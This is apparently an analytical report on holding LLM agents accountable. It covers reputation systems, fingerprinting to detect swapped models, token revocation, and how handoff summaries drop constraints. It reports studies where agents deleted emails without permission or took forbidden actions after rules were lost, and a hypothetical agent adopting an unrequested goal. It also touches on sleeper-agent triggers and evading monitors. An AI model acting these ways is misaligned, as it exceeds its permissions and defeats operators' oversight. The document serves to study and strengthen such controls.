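*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a reputation system for a simulated society of 20 agents. Some agents were instructed to be selfish and others to be cooperative. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner, and it decided whether to stay in contact.

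The agents took part in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the second, residents could join a voluntary scheme to save electricity. In the third, an agent that received an investment could keep more of the proceeds than it had promised. The table gives the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, over five runs.

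| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet. Without it, Qwen3 plus cooperated 10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25%.

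Hu and colleagues reply that the simulation left out the conditions that make reputation unreliable. This is fair, since there were no attackers and no agent could change its name, swap its model or copy itself. RepuNet therefore cannot show that reputation would work on an open marketplace.

It does weaken the claim about sanctions, though. Cooperation rose from 9% to 93% even though the models' weights were fixed during the games, as Hu and colleagues say agents' weights generally are. A record can influence a model if the controlling software puts it in the model's context. The effect is hard to interpret, however, because the prompts asked the agents to think about reputation, which may have hinted at the expected behaviour. Agents could also avoid partners they distrusted, so some of the rise may come from better choice of partners instead of better conduct by the selfish agents.

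### Whether better engineering would help

Developers are making models' personas more stable, but Hu and colleagues argue that good behaviour is a property of one configuration, so it may not survive when the operator replaces a part. A stable persona also doesn't prevent an agent from being copied or its memories from being deleted.

Another possible remedy is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works, so an agent could learn from a penalty. But Hu and colleagues argue that the agent's behaviour would also shift constantly, so old ratings would predict it less well, and that its operator could still copy it.

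This reply is weaker than it seems. People also learn continually, but their records remain useful because people usually change slowly. A record's usefulness to a seller depends on how fast the agent changes compared with how fast ratings accumulate. An operator has some control over how fast its agent changes. Tern could keep one model and one set of instructions for six months, and its ratings over that period would describe much the same agent. But sellers would have to trust Tern's claim that it had made no changes.

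### Sanctions on the operator

Companies have no bodies, yet their reputations matter. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately depends on people: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution, and employees lose their jobs. But the same kinds of people are behind Tern's agents. If Northgate's rating falls, sellers may demand payment in advance. Tern's managers then have a reason to correct the notes or go back to the better model, so the sanction can work even if the model feels nothing.

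Hu and colleagues accept that an operator can be held accountable when it is identifiable, as it is for most agents that run on a developer's service today. They expect identifiable operators to become less common as chains of delegation grow longer and more agents run without a principal. The objection fails for agents without a principal. But Hu and colleagues are forecasting how people will deploy agents, and rules on registration or payment could change that. Their forecast also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that reputation cannot discipline an agent when nobody behind it could respond to the sanction.

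They are more persuasive about how a score can weaken accountability. A marketplace might treat a low rating as punishment enough and never pursue Tern. A high rating might lead a bicycle shop to trust an agent with far more money than its past orders justify. Both risks are smaller if the rating is openly attached to Tern. It then measures how well Tern chooses and supervises its agents. A restaurant's reputation can similarly survive a change of cook if the owner hires carefully.

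### Binding a record to a configuration

Instead of reputation, Hu and colleagues would rely on three mechanisms, including software that monitors agents' actions as they happen and automatically restricts or stops any agent that departs from its declared behaviour. At Tern, the software could hold any payment to a supplier that no person had approved. Holding the payment would have limited the damage from B's mistake more reliably than any rating.

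The third mechanism, configuration binding, ties an agent's identity to its current parts, and a change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. The reset is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, because it is useful only if someone relies on the record between resets. Configuration binding makes reputation more precise instead of replacing it. Even a marketplace that relied mainly on limits would have to decide how much a given agent may spend, and the past performance of the same configuration would be obvious evidence.

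For Tern, binding could work like this:

1. Tern's software computes a hash of the weights, the instructions and the list of tools. A hash is the kind of fingerprint that AGTP uses.
2. An issuer includes the hash in the agent's signed credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that does this with the model's parameters and software version, so that changing the model invalidates the identity.
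3. A separate check confirms that the agent now running matches the hash.
4. The marketplace attaches each rating to the hash as well as to Tern.

Without the third step, Tern could publish the hash of a good model and run a cheaper one. One way to do the check is hardware attestation, in which a protected part of the computer measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key the operator cannot extract. The other way is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which converts a program's execution into a form it can prove. The operator commits to a program, runs it and produces a proof. A seller can then verify that the agent used a certified configuration without seeing Tern's instructions.

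Tern rents its model, so a proof about its own program could cover the request to the developer's servers and the answer that came back, but not which weights produced the answer. The developer would have to supply its own attestation or proof of the weights used.

#### How large a change should reset the record

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that configuration binding has a granularity problem, because someone has to decide which changes count. In Tern's log, B started on 16 March with notes 12 and was using notes 31 by 19 March. If every saved note counted as a change, B's record would have restarted 19 times in three days.

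A short calculation shows how much information this throws away. Suppose each order has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, and n orders in a row go well. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After 300 good orders, p is at most about 1%, but after three it could be as high as 63%, so a seller who sees only the orders since B's last note has learned almost nothing about p.

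Leaving memory out of the hash creates the opposite problem. When B wrote in its memory that the false supplier had already been checked, its weights, instructions and tools stayed the same, so it would have kept the good record it had earned before then.

As a compromise, a marketplace could reset the record for a new model, give old ratings less weight after a change of instructions, and ignore most changes to the agent's notes but flag any change to its list of approved suppliers. Somebody would still have to judge which changes matter, and Tern would have a reason to present a large change as a small one. The alternative is to test whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

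### Behavioural fingerprinting

A behavioural fingerprint is a record of how an agent or model typically responds, which a checker can compare with its later responses. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a version for coding agents that rely on a model on someone else's servers:

1. The checker runs a set of test prompts through the agent while it is connected to a source that the checker accepts as genuine.
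2. The checker freezes the results as a reference.
3. Later, the checker runs the same prompts through the service under test and compares the results.
4. If the difference persists over repeated checks, it is evidence that the model has changed.

The check can also return "unknown", which means the results do not sufficiently support any registered model. This result does not reveal which model is running.

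In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) combine a model hash with a behavioural fingerprint based on statistics such as response time and the share of requests an agent refuses. They ran no experiments and report no error rates. In their worked example, a trading agent's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. They set the tolerance at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a reading of 280 raises an alert, while a reading of 230 would pass.

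Ramil and colleagues also prove that the system detects a swapped model, but only on the assumption that the swap moves at least one monitored statistic beyond its tolerance. They acknowledge that an attacker who keeps every statistic within tolerance escapes detection, and that a slow network could cause a false alarm. Response time is also a poor guide to honesty, since an agent can approve a false invoice as quickly as a real one.

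*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) measured error rates in detecting when a different model takes over partway through a conversation. With four reference responses per turn, its better methods detected 89% to 95% of substitutions after checking four turns, and wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of sessions with no substitution. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to between 0% and 2%, but it needed eight reference responses per turn to detect 81% to 97% of substitutions.

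Those rates are good enough to justify a closer look at an agent, but not to punish its operator. Suppose a marketplace checks 10,000 sessions, of which 100 use a substituted model. If the check detects 92% of substitutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions, it raises 92 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. If it detects 90% and wrongly flags 1%, it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

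*Contagious Fingerprints* reports that what counts as a change depends on the scoring method. Some methods test which model is answering, while others test the exact configuration that serves it. A seller might care about a change of model but not a change of configuration.

Fingerprints could also help connect an old record to a new name. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a method for judging whether two conversations come from the same model with the same instructions, even if the agent is new to the method. Investigators could use it to group scam messages by source. If Northgate's agents also talked to sellers, a match between their conversations and Parts Buyer's would suggest that the agents were related. It would not prove that Tern ran both, because another company could use the same model and instructions, or a thief could have copied them.

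*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that fingerprinting can detect unintended changes to a model, but that simple versions cannot prove identity against an adversary who conceals an update. Even an honest service's outputs vary, because the computers that run the model introduce differences. According to the paper, this variation is large enough to defeat methods that treat the distribution of a model's outputs as a direct stand-in for the model.

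A fingerprint can also miss a change that appears only in rare cases. Hu and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they encounter a particular trigger. B's problem was similar, though perhaps unplanned. Fingerprints taken before and after B wrote its note about the false supplier would probably match, unless a test invoice came from that supplier.

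## Withdrawing an agent's authority, and what happens to its copies

A marketplace or operator that finds a faulty agent can try to revoke its authority, which means withdrawing a credential or permission before it would have expired. If Tern revokes B's permission to approve invoices, any service that checks the permission will reject B's approvals, but B can keep running. Revoking a credential does not delete a model's weights or stop a copy running elsewhere.

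Shutting an agent down leaves the opposite gap. When Tern ended B, the payment credential stayed valid, and D now uses it.

### Six things to revoke

| What someone revokes | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One access token | Calls that use that token | The agent's other tokens, and any new one it can obtain |
| A key | New signatures by anyone who holds the key, including a thief | Agents with other keys, and tokens that services accept without a signature |
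| An instance's authority | Everything issued to B alone | A, C and D, and B's own process until someone shuts it down |
| A configuration | Every agent that services recognise as having those parts | An agent with the same fault and one trivial change |
| A line of descent | The recorded copies, sub-agents and successors of one agent | Copies that nobody recorded |
| An operator's right to run agents | All of Tern's agents, at services that enforce the ban | Agents at other services, or under a company that nobody has linked to Tern |

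A wider revocation is harder to evade, but it stops more agents that did nothing wrong. Tern cannot revoke only B's ability to pay, because all four instances share one credential. Sharif describes the same problem in OAuth, where revocation applies to the registered application and not to individual agents running under it. Sharif also points out that an agent's payments do not depend on a user's session, so logging Ines out would not have stopped B either.

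### How a service finds out

The simplest way to withdraw an agent's authority is to let it expire, which requires no message. A signed access token includes its expiry time, and the supplier refuses it after that. An agent with a long job also has a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. To cut the agent off, the issuer stops exchanging the refresh token.

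NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft written for US agencies and their cloud providers, recommended that access tokens last no more than an hour. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September. According to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026), it keeps the one-hour limit and applies it to tokens that AI agents use. The final version is voluntary and leaves the wider risks of agents' access to later guidance. An hour is a long time for software that can place an order every second. IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), an early draft of the Transaction Tokens specification, suggested lifetimes of a few minutes, such as five.

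**Revocation requests.** Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way to cancel a token early. The standard is also known as RFC 7009. It works like this:

1. The software that holds the token sends it to the server that issued it, together with the software's own credentials.
2. The server checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this software. If not, it refuses.
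3. The server invalidates the token. If it was a refresh token, the server should also invalidate every access token that came from the same grant, provided it supports that.
4. The server confirms. It sends the same confirmation if the token was already invalid, since the sender has what it wanted. If the server reports that it is unavailable, the sender must assume that the token still works.

The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Tern could therefore cancel B's refresh token and still leave B with an access token that worked until it expired. The supplier may not hear about the cancellation either, because a self-contained token includes everything the supplier needs to approve a request without contacting the server. RFC 7009 leaves it to the companies involved to arrange a faster warning.

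An issuer can publish a signed status list showing which tokens are still valid. Each token has a numbered position in the list, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. Suppliers download the list at regular intervals. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. Because a supplier downloads the whole list, the issuer does not learn which agent placed an order, but the supplier may be working from an old copy. In its draft, NIST advised providers to consider an IETF specification for such lists.

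With **live checks**, the token is only a reference number, so the supplier has to ask the issuing server what the token allows each time an agent presents it. Once the server records a revocation, the next call fails.

### How many calls get through

The following example is illustrative. An agent and three sub-agents each make two calls a second. Their tokens last ten minutes, and no service checks them live. If all four agents received new tokens just before Tern revoked their authority, the number of calls that could still succeed is

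4 agents × 2 calls per second × 600 seconds = 4,800.

With one-minute tokens, the number falls to 480. If the revocation came at a random point in the tokens' lifetimes, the average would be half as many. The table compares these arrangements with others for the same four agents, all dealing with one supplier.

| Arrangement | Most calls after revocation | Requests to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|
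| One-hour tokens | 28,800 | 4 |
| Ten-minute tokens | 4,800 | 24 |
| One-minute tokens | 480 | 240 |
| Ten-minute tokens, with a status list downloaded every 30 seconds | 240 | 144 |
| A live check on every call | Only calls already in progress | 28,800 |

These figures assume that the issuer refuses to renew the tokens and that a sub-agent's token expires no later than its parent's. If the main agent can sign its sub-agents' tokens itself, it could sign three new ten-minute tokens just before its own expires. The sub-agents could then keep acting for almost 20 minutes, and the total would rise from 4,800 to about 8,400.

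The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. Thousands of price checks may do no harm, while one call can pay a false invoice. A cap on total spending would limit the loss even if revocation were slow.

### Revoking a whole chain

When Ines withdraws A's authority, she presumably wants the sub-agents A created to stop too. A cascading revocation would do that in four steps:

1. The issuer records which grant each new grant came from.
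2. When Ines revokes A's grant, the issuer finds every grant below it, including A1's and those of any agents A1 created.
3. It refuses to renew all of them and marks them as revoked.
4. A supplier that receives a request from A1 checks the status of every grant in the chain, not just the last one.

The fourth step protects against an incomplete search. Even if the issuer missed A1's grant, the supplier would see that A's grant was no longer valid.

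RFC 7009 lets a server revoke related tokens but leaves that choice to the server's policy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a fuller design in which an operator can revoke one token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or all tokens in a delegation chain. The Alliance promises that a revocation will take effect everywhere in under 30 seconds, but gives no measurements to support the figure. In the example above, 30 seconds would still allow 240 calls.

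Revocation is harder when a chain crosses company boundaries. NIST warned that where services check tokens independently, cutting off every access token linked to one user is extremely complicated and may be impossible. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that tells a server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. The request goes to only one server, so if A had hired a freight company's agent, which had hired another, someone would have to alert each company's server. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose a shared layer that would enforce revocations across different agent protocols. This would save time in an emergency, but a mistake or break-in at the shared layer could stop agents at many companies.

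Revoking tokens does not help if a thief has the issuer's signing key, because the thief can sign new ones. The issuer then has to stop publishing the matching public key, so that services no longer recognise it, and destroy every copy of the private key, including backups. Honest agents whose tokens were signed with that key also lose access. NIST cites an attack in which foreign hackers forged tokens with an exposed key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The key should have worked only in the provider's consumer systems, but faulty checks let it work in government systems too. According to Mascellino, the final guidance tells issuers to limit each key to the narrowest sensible boundary. If Tern used separate signing keys for its agents and its staff, it could cancel the agents' key without locking out the staff.

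### The costs of live checks

Live checks seem to solve the problem of delay, but they have three costs.

Central checks slow agents down. If every call needs a check that takes 50 milliseconds, a job with 1,000 calls in a row takes 50 seconds longer. NIST noted that central checks have long seemed impractical for large, decentralised systems, and that they usually do not work between organisations.

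They also make every supplier depend on one server. If the server fails, a supplier can refuse all agents, which stops honest business, or accept them all, which lets revoked agents back in and gives attackers a reason to cause an outage.

Finally, whoever runs the server can see every act it approves. They would know when each of Tern's agents placed an order and with which supplier. For personal agents, this raises the same privacy problem as agent IDs.

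A sensible compromise is to use live checks for payments, contracts and changes to bank details, and short-lived tokens for searches. An agent that mostly compares prices would then need few live checks, and the server would receive less information about it.

There is little public evidence on how fast companies cut off agents. The closest figure covers leaked passwords and keys of all kinds. NHIMG, a group that promotes better management of software identities, cites a 2026 report by the security company GitGuardian, which found that 64% of valid secrets leaked in 2022 still worked. Nobody had revoked these secrets, so the figure does not show how long revocation takes once someone orders it. But it suggests that the larger delay may be in noticing a problem and deciding to act, which faster technology would not fix. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking how organisations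 should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

### Whether innocent copies should stop too

A and C approved no false invoices. Whether they should lose access along with B depends on what revocation is for.

Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to hold agents accountable. The individualist approach treats each agent as a separate unit with a lasting identity. If B causes harm, B loses its registration and any deposit, its operator may have to pay, and similar agents keep operating. The relational approach defines an agent by its roles, such as who supervises it, which agents it works with and which organisation it belongs to. After the same harm, B would receive the heaviest penalty, but any agent supervising it might face extra monitoring. A and C might go on probation if they had a duty to check B's work. Later agents in the same lineage, including D, would face more scrutiny.

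The best argument for inherited sanctions is that Tern could easily evade a ban on B alone by starting another copy, which may have the same fault. Spreading part of the penalty gives the people and agents around B a reason to catch mistakes early.

But inherited sanctions can also encourage concealment. If D would be sanctioned for being B's successor, Tern has a reason not to record that D came from B, and the descent log works only if operators record descent honestly. Agents that share a punishment may also fail to report one another's mistakes. A competitor could exploit the rule by sending one deceptive email to B in the hope of shutting down all of Tern's agents.

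It is also hard to say where a lineage ends, since many unrelated businesses run agents on the same model.

Much of the disagreement disappears if suspension is a precaution and not a punishment. Let p be the chance that A has the same fault as B, L the loss per hour if a faulty A keeps running, and C the cost per hour of stopping it. On average, a suspension is worthwhile if

p × L > C.

Suppose L is €2,000 and C is €150. Before Tern knows why B failed, it might put p at 30%. The expected loss is then €600 an hour, which is more than C, so A should stop. If an engineer finds the cause in a note that only B and D have, p might fall to 2%. That reduces the expected loss to €40 an hour, which is less than C, so A should go back to work. D should stay suspended because its p is close to 100%.

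Tern should not decide alone whether to stop A if other people would bear the loss, because it would give more weight to the harm of stopping A than to the harm of letting it run. A marketplace has the opposite bias, since it loses little by suspending one buyer. Any fine or lasting ban should depend on what Tern did wrong, not on how many copies B had.

### New agents and continuing agents

Suppose a marketplace permanently revokes B's access, and Tern then applies to register D as a "new" agent. Under the individualist approach, Leibo and colleagues define a new agent as one that starts from default settings, inherits no saved state and has its own keys. D doesn't qualify because it has B's notes and payment credential.

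Suppose Tern starts another instance, E, with empty notes and its own key. E seems to pass the test, which is the right result if B's fault was in its notes. But if the fault was in the instructions, E has it too, and a faulty agent has returned. "Default settings" would need a stricter definition that also excluded the part that failed.

Under the relational approach, E may keep B's reputation and some of its relationships. To make a fresh start, E would need a new lineage, supervisor and organisation, and other agents would have to accept it. All of them might share the punishment if E caused harm, so they would have good reason to refuse. This makes evasion difficult, but it could also prevent an honest operator from replacing a bad agent with a good one.

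What Tern may do is a separate question from whether E is new. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a sanctioned operator should perhaps be barred from creating new agents, or have to start them on probation. They compare the evasion they want to prevent to a "phoenix company", which carries on a failed company's business while leaving its liabilities behind. Probation seems fairer for a careless operator, and a ban for one that cheated on purpose. For Tern, probation might mean a low spending limit, one-minute tokens and human approval of every new supplier for six months. Either measure works only if the marketplace can tell that Northgate is Tern.

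A banned operator can still run agents without registering them. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a medieval outlaw, who lost the protection of the law. Registered agents would refuse to deal with it, or risk sanctions themselves, and the companies that supply models would check a list of sanctioned agents before serving an agent. Leibo and colleagues assume that these companies are few and easy to identify. That may be true of the companies that train the best models, but an operator who has downloaded open weights does not need them. Revocation would stop a thief's copy of B from paying with Tern's credential, but the copy could keep running on an open-weight model.

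### Restoring a repaired agent

Leibo and colleagues list several purposes of sanctions, including deterring others and removing a faulty agent, but say reform may be the most important. A permanent ban on an agent that Tern has repaired would serve none of these purposes well. It would also encourage operators to replace or rename a faulty agent instead of admitting the fault and fixing it. Leibo and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities managed shared resources better when they could choose between mild and severe sanctions.

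To restore D's access, Tern could do the following:

1. Identify the fault, in this case the note that lists the false supplier as already checked.
2. Correct it, and look for the same note in every other instance and memory store.
3. Test D on the nine false invoices and on new ones that use the same trick.
4. Give D a new token with a low limit, and raise the limit as its orders go well.

When a suspended agent returns, RFC 7009 does not allow anyone to use its revoked token again. The public record should show both the suspension and the return, so a seller can decide how much weight to give each.

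The tests in the third step are necessary but weak evidence. D could learn to reject those nine invoices and still approve a tenth from another false supplier. Someone other than Tern should choose at least some of the test cases.

Tern also cannot keep D's 300 good ratings while arguing that the false invoices no longer count because the repair made D a different agent. If the repair changed only one note, most of the good record is probably still relevant, and so is the fact that Tern let the note through.

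### When a revocation is wrong

RFC 7009 discusses malicious revocation but treats it as a minor threat. An attacker would need both the token and the software's credentials, and could do more damage by using the token than by revoking it. After a revocation, the software would ask the user for permission again. That is reasonable for an app with a person in front of it, but if an agent orders medicine for a clinic overnight, there may be nobody awake to approve a new grant.

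RFC 7009 lets software revoke its own tokens. It also recognises that the person who gave permission may withdraw it, and that the server may revoke tokens to deal with a security threat. Parecki would also let security software and outside login providers order revocation. This makes revocation faster, but an attacker who took over one of those systems could use it to lock out every user.

Who can issue a stop order should depend on how much it stops. Ines should be able to suspend B at once, and a marketplace should be able to block an agent from its own site. An order that stops all of Tern's agents everywhere could close the business, so it should come from a court or regulator, except for a short emergency suspension.

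A revocation request under RFC 7009 has no field for a reason, and software must be ready for its tokens to stop working at any time. An agent that receives a bare error message may mistake the revocation for a technical fault and try another way to finish the task. The message should therefore make clear that someone stopped the agent deliberately.

Warning an operator before suspending its agent is risky, because a dishonest operator could use the time to move money or start unregistered copies. It is safer to suspend the agent first and then immediately tell the operator the reason, the evidence and who gave the order. A permanent ban can wait until the operator has had a chance to reply.

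**Appeal.** Leibo and colleagues, discussing AI systems that settle disputes, note that people trust human judges partly because they can appeal decisions and hold judges responsible for misconduct. A system that automatically revokes access needs similar safeguards, because checks such as behavioural fingerprinting can raise several false alarms for each correct one. Someone who did not order the suspension should review it by a fixed deadline, and the suspension should end if nobody confirms it by then.

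**Dependent users.** Revocation can harm people who have done nothing wrong and may not know the agent exists. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that runs part of a supply chain or payment system to a bank that is "too big to fail". Services that rely on such an agent need a replacement ready before they have to stop it. The replacement should not share the part of the original agent most likely to fail.

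A partial revocation may also be enough. If small bicycle shops have paid Northgate in advance, the marketplace could stop it from taking new orders but let it complete existing ones under human supervision. Withdrawing all its access to payments would protect future customers but also stop Northgate from refunding the shops it already owes.

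## What a successor inherits from its predecessor's notes

Tern can revoke every credential it issued to B, but D still starts from B's notes. D usually cannot tell which lines came from Ines, which B checked and which B only assumed.

### Facts, constraints, plans and goals

Handoff notes can carry four kinds of content:

| Content | Example from B's notes | How it can mislead D |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The new supplier is already checked | The supplier does not exist |
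| A constraint | Ask Ines before changing a supplier's bank details | A later summary omits the rule or turns it into advice |
| An unfinished plan | Three more invoices from the new supplier are ready to pay | D completes work that should have stopped |
| A goal | Send fewer invoices to Ines | Nobody at Tern asked for this |

Goals are the hardest to spot, because an agent can write one down as an ordinary task. Suppose B noticed that one brake maker, Calder, made the fewest mistakes on its invoices. Without being asked, B started moving brake orders to Calder so that fewer invoices would need Ines's attention. When Tern shut B down, the last line of its notes was "To do: move remaining brake orders to Calder".

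D has no grounds to doubt this line. But the line leaves out B's reason, so D can't judge whether it was a good one, and may turn down a cheaper offer to finish the job. D might then write in its own notes that Calder is Tern's preferred brake supplier. The next successor would mistake B's idea for company policy, even though no agent in the chain had lied or broken a rule.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much survives a single summary. It lists the contents of an agent's working context in 200 cases, with about 28 items in each. Facts made up 38% of the items, progress on the task 24%, constraints and goals 21%, and statements of how certain something was 17%. Twelve summarisers preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%.

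A summary can score high on this test and still be false. *CompAct-Bench* does not count a statement as a distortion if it faithfully repeats something the original agent believed but had not verified, so B's line about the false supplier would count as preserved.

### How constraints get lost

Summaries preserve the task better than the rules for doing it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules, which barred them from copying the original, using the internet, and writing a program that derives from the original or merely wraps it. On average, the first compaction summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Each summary drew on the one before, so nothing restored a rule once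 it was lost.

The models differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its files, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation. At Tern, a summary would probably keep an order for 200 brake pads but might drop the rule about bank details.

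A missing rule does not always explain bad behaviour, though. In the program-building tests, the cheating began before the first summary.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after a rule disappears. An agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message asked it to continue but gave no permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

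In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of constraints, compared with 81% in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. The 17% figure is probably close to a worst case, because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and placed a single instruction at the start of a very long history, often stitched together from separate conversations. But even for constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, their best method kept only 29%.

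### When a requirement becomes advice

A constraint can also stay in the notes and lose its force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which an agent had to obtain something, such as a security approval, before it could act. Each test had three stages:

1. A reviewing agent with all the information found that the approval was missing.
2. A second agent wrote the handoff.
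3. A third agent, which saw the handoff but not the full policy, chose what to do.

The approval was missing throughout, and the reviewer correctly identified the problem in all 1,296 main runs, so any later mistake came from the handoff or from how the third agent used it.

| Type of handoff | Constraint lost or weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The full constraint, passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
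| Summaries that keep a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| An existing plan, with the constraint fitted around it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| The approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In one example, a document still needed security approval, but the handoff listed this as a formality to complete later. The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

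Sun and colleagues designed most of the handoffs in the table to put the constraint under pressure, so the table does not show how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. They also told the third agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass. In a separate comparison under similar conditions, however, a normal handoff weakened the constraint in all 48 runs and led to the forbidden action in 54% of them. A light summary weakened it in a quarter of the runs and never led to the forbidden action. An operator who looked only at the agents' actions would have found nothing wrong with the light summary, although the next agent to receive it might be less careful.

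### What a chain of notes cannot carry

Even an honest and careful writer may not know which of its observations matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tests this with 56 small text games whose rules the players must discover. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out that two of the lamps show the correct settings for the dials. Players score from 0 to 5 in each round, and agents given a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always score close to 5.

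Liu had one agent play eight rounds of a game and remember everything. For comparison, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The starting position changed every round, so a successor needed the rules rather than a list of moves.

All six models did worse in the chain than as a lone agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the lone agent had after four rounds. For the other two, it did about as well as the lone agent had after two and a half or three rounds. Between 19% and 48% of what the lone agent gained from experience did not carry over through the notes.

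To find the cause, Liu added two more arrangements and compared the average scores in rounds 5 to 8:

| Symbol | Arrangement | Score of GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst games |
|---|---|---|
| M | One agent remembers everything | 4.24 |
| F | Each new agent gets the full record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| C | Each new agent gets a note, whose writer could read the full record | 3.47 |
| R | Each new agent gets a note, whose writer saw only the previous note and its own round | 1.65 |

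The total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Shortening the record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra. It was 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, partly because Terra was worse at summarising the full record.

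Liu's explanation is that some rules take several rounds to work out. An agent that has seen only one round leaves out an observation it cannot interpret, so its successor can never combine that observation with its own. Asking the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help much, because the writer had not yet understood the rule.

Chains also preserved mistakes. When a note contained a false statement about a rule, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time. GPT-6 Astra repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it only 20% of the time. These players could test a false rule by playing, but D may get no sign that B's line about the supplier is false until somebody at Tern questions a payment.

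The games are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that the loss would be as large in real work.

### What notes save

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the effect of withholding a predecessor's notes, which an operator might do because notes can mislead. KC and Budathoki had an agent running on a Qwen model start 75 software repairs, interrupted it at 181 points and froze the files at each one. A new agent then took over with the original task, the files and one of four kinds of history. Across three successor models, this gave 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of events (model actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved.

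| History the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Notes under fixed headings | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Notes reduced the successor's work by 20% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of note. They had a smaller effect on the number of tasks solved, which was statistically clear only for Devstral. The saving matters most when the predecessor has already tried a repair, seen it fail and tried again. The files show the latest change but not which tests failed or why, so a successor without notes has to repeat those tests.

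On unfinished repairs, Gemma solved slightly fewer tasks with its predecessor's notes than without them. KC and Budathoki suggest that notes can do harm if they omit crucial evidence or if a successor trusts the predecessor's interpretation too much.

### Inheriting a changed goal

The goal never changed in those repairs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a successor also inherits its predecessor's departure from instructions. In the simulation, an agent invests money for a fictional hedge fund. Its instructions are to maximise profit, but messages from stakeholders urge it to reduce emissions instead, and no stock serves both aims.

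They measured drift at step t as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Oₜ) / Tₜ

where S is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, O the money in stocks that fit the opposing aim, and T the total budget. If all the money follows the instructions, drift is 0, and if it all goes against them, drift is 1. With 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2. The measure depends on current holdings, so an agent that corrects its course can get back to 0.

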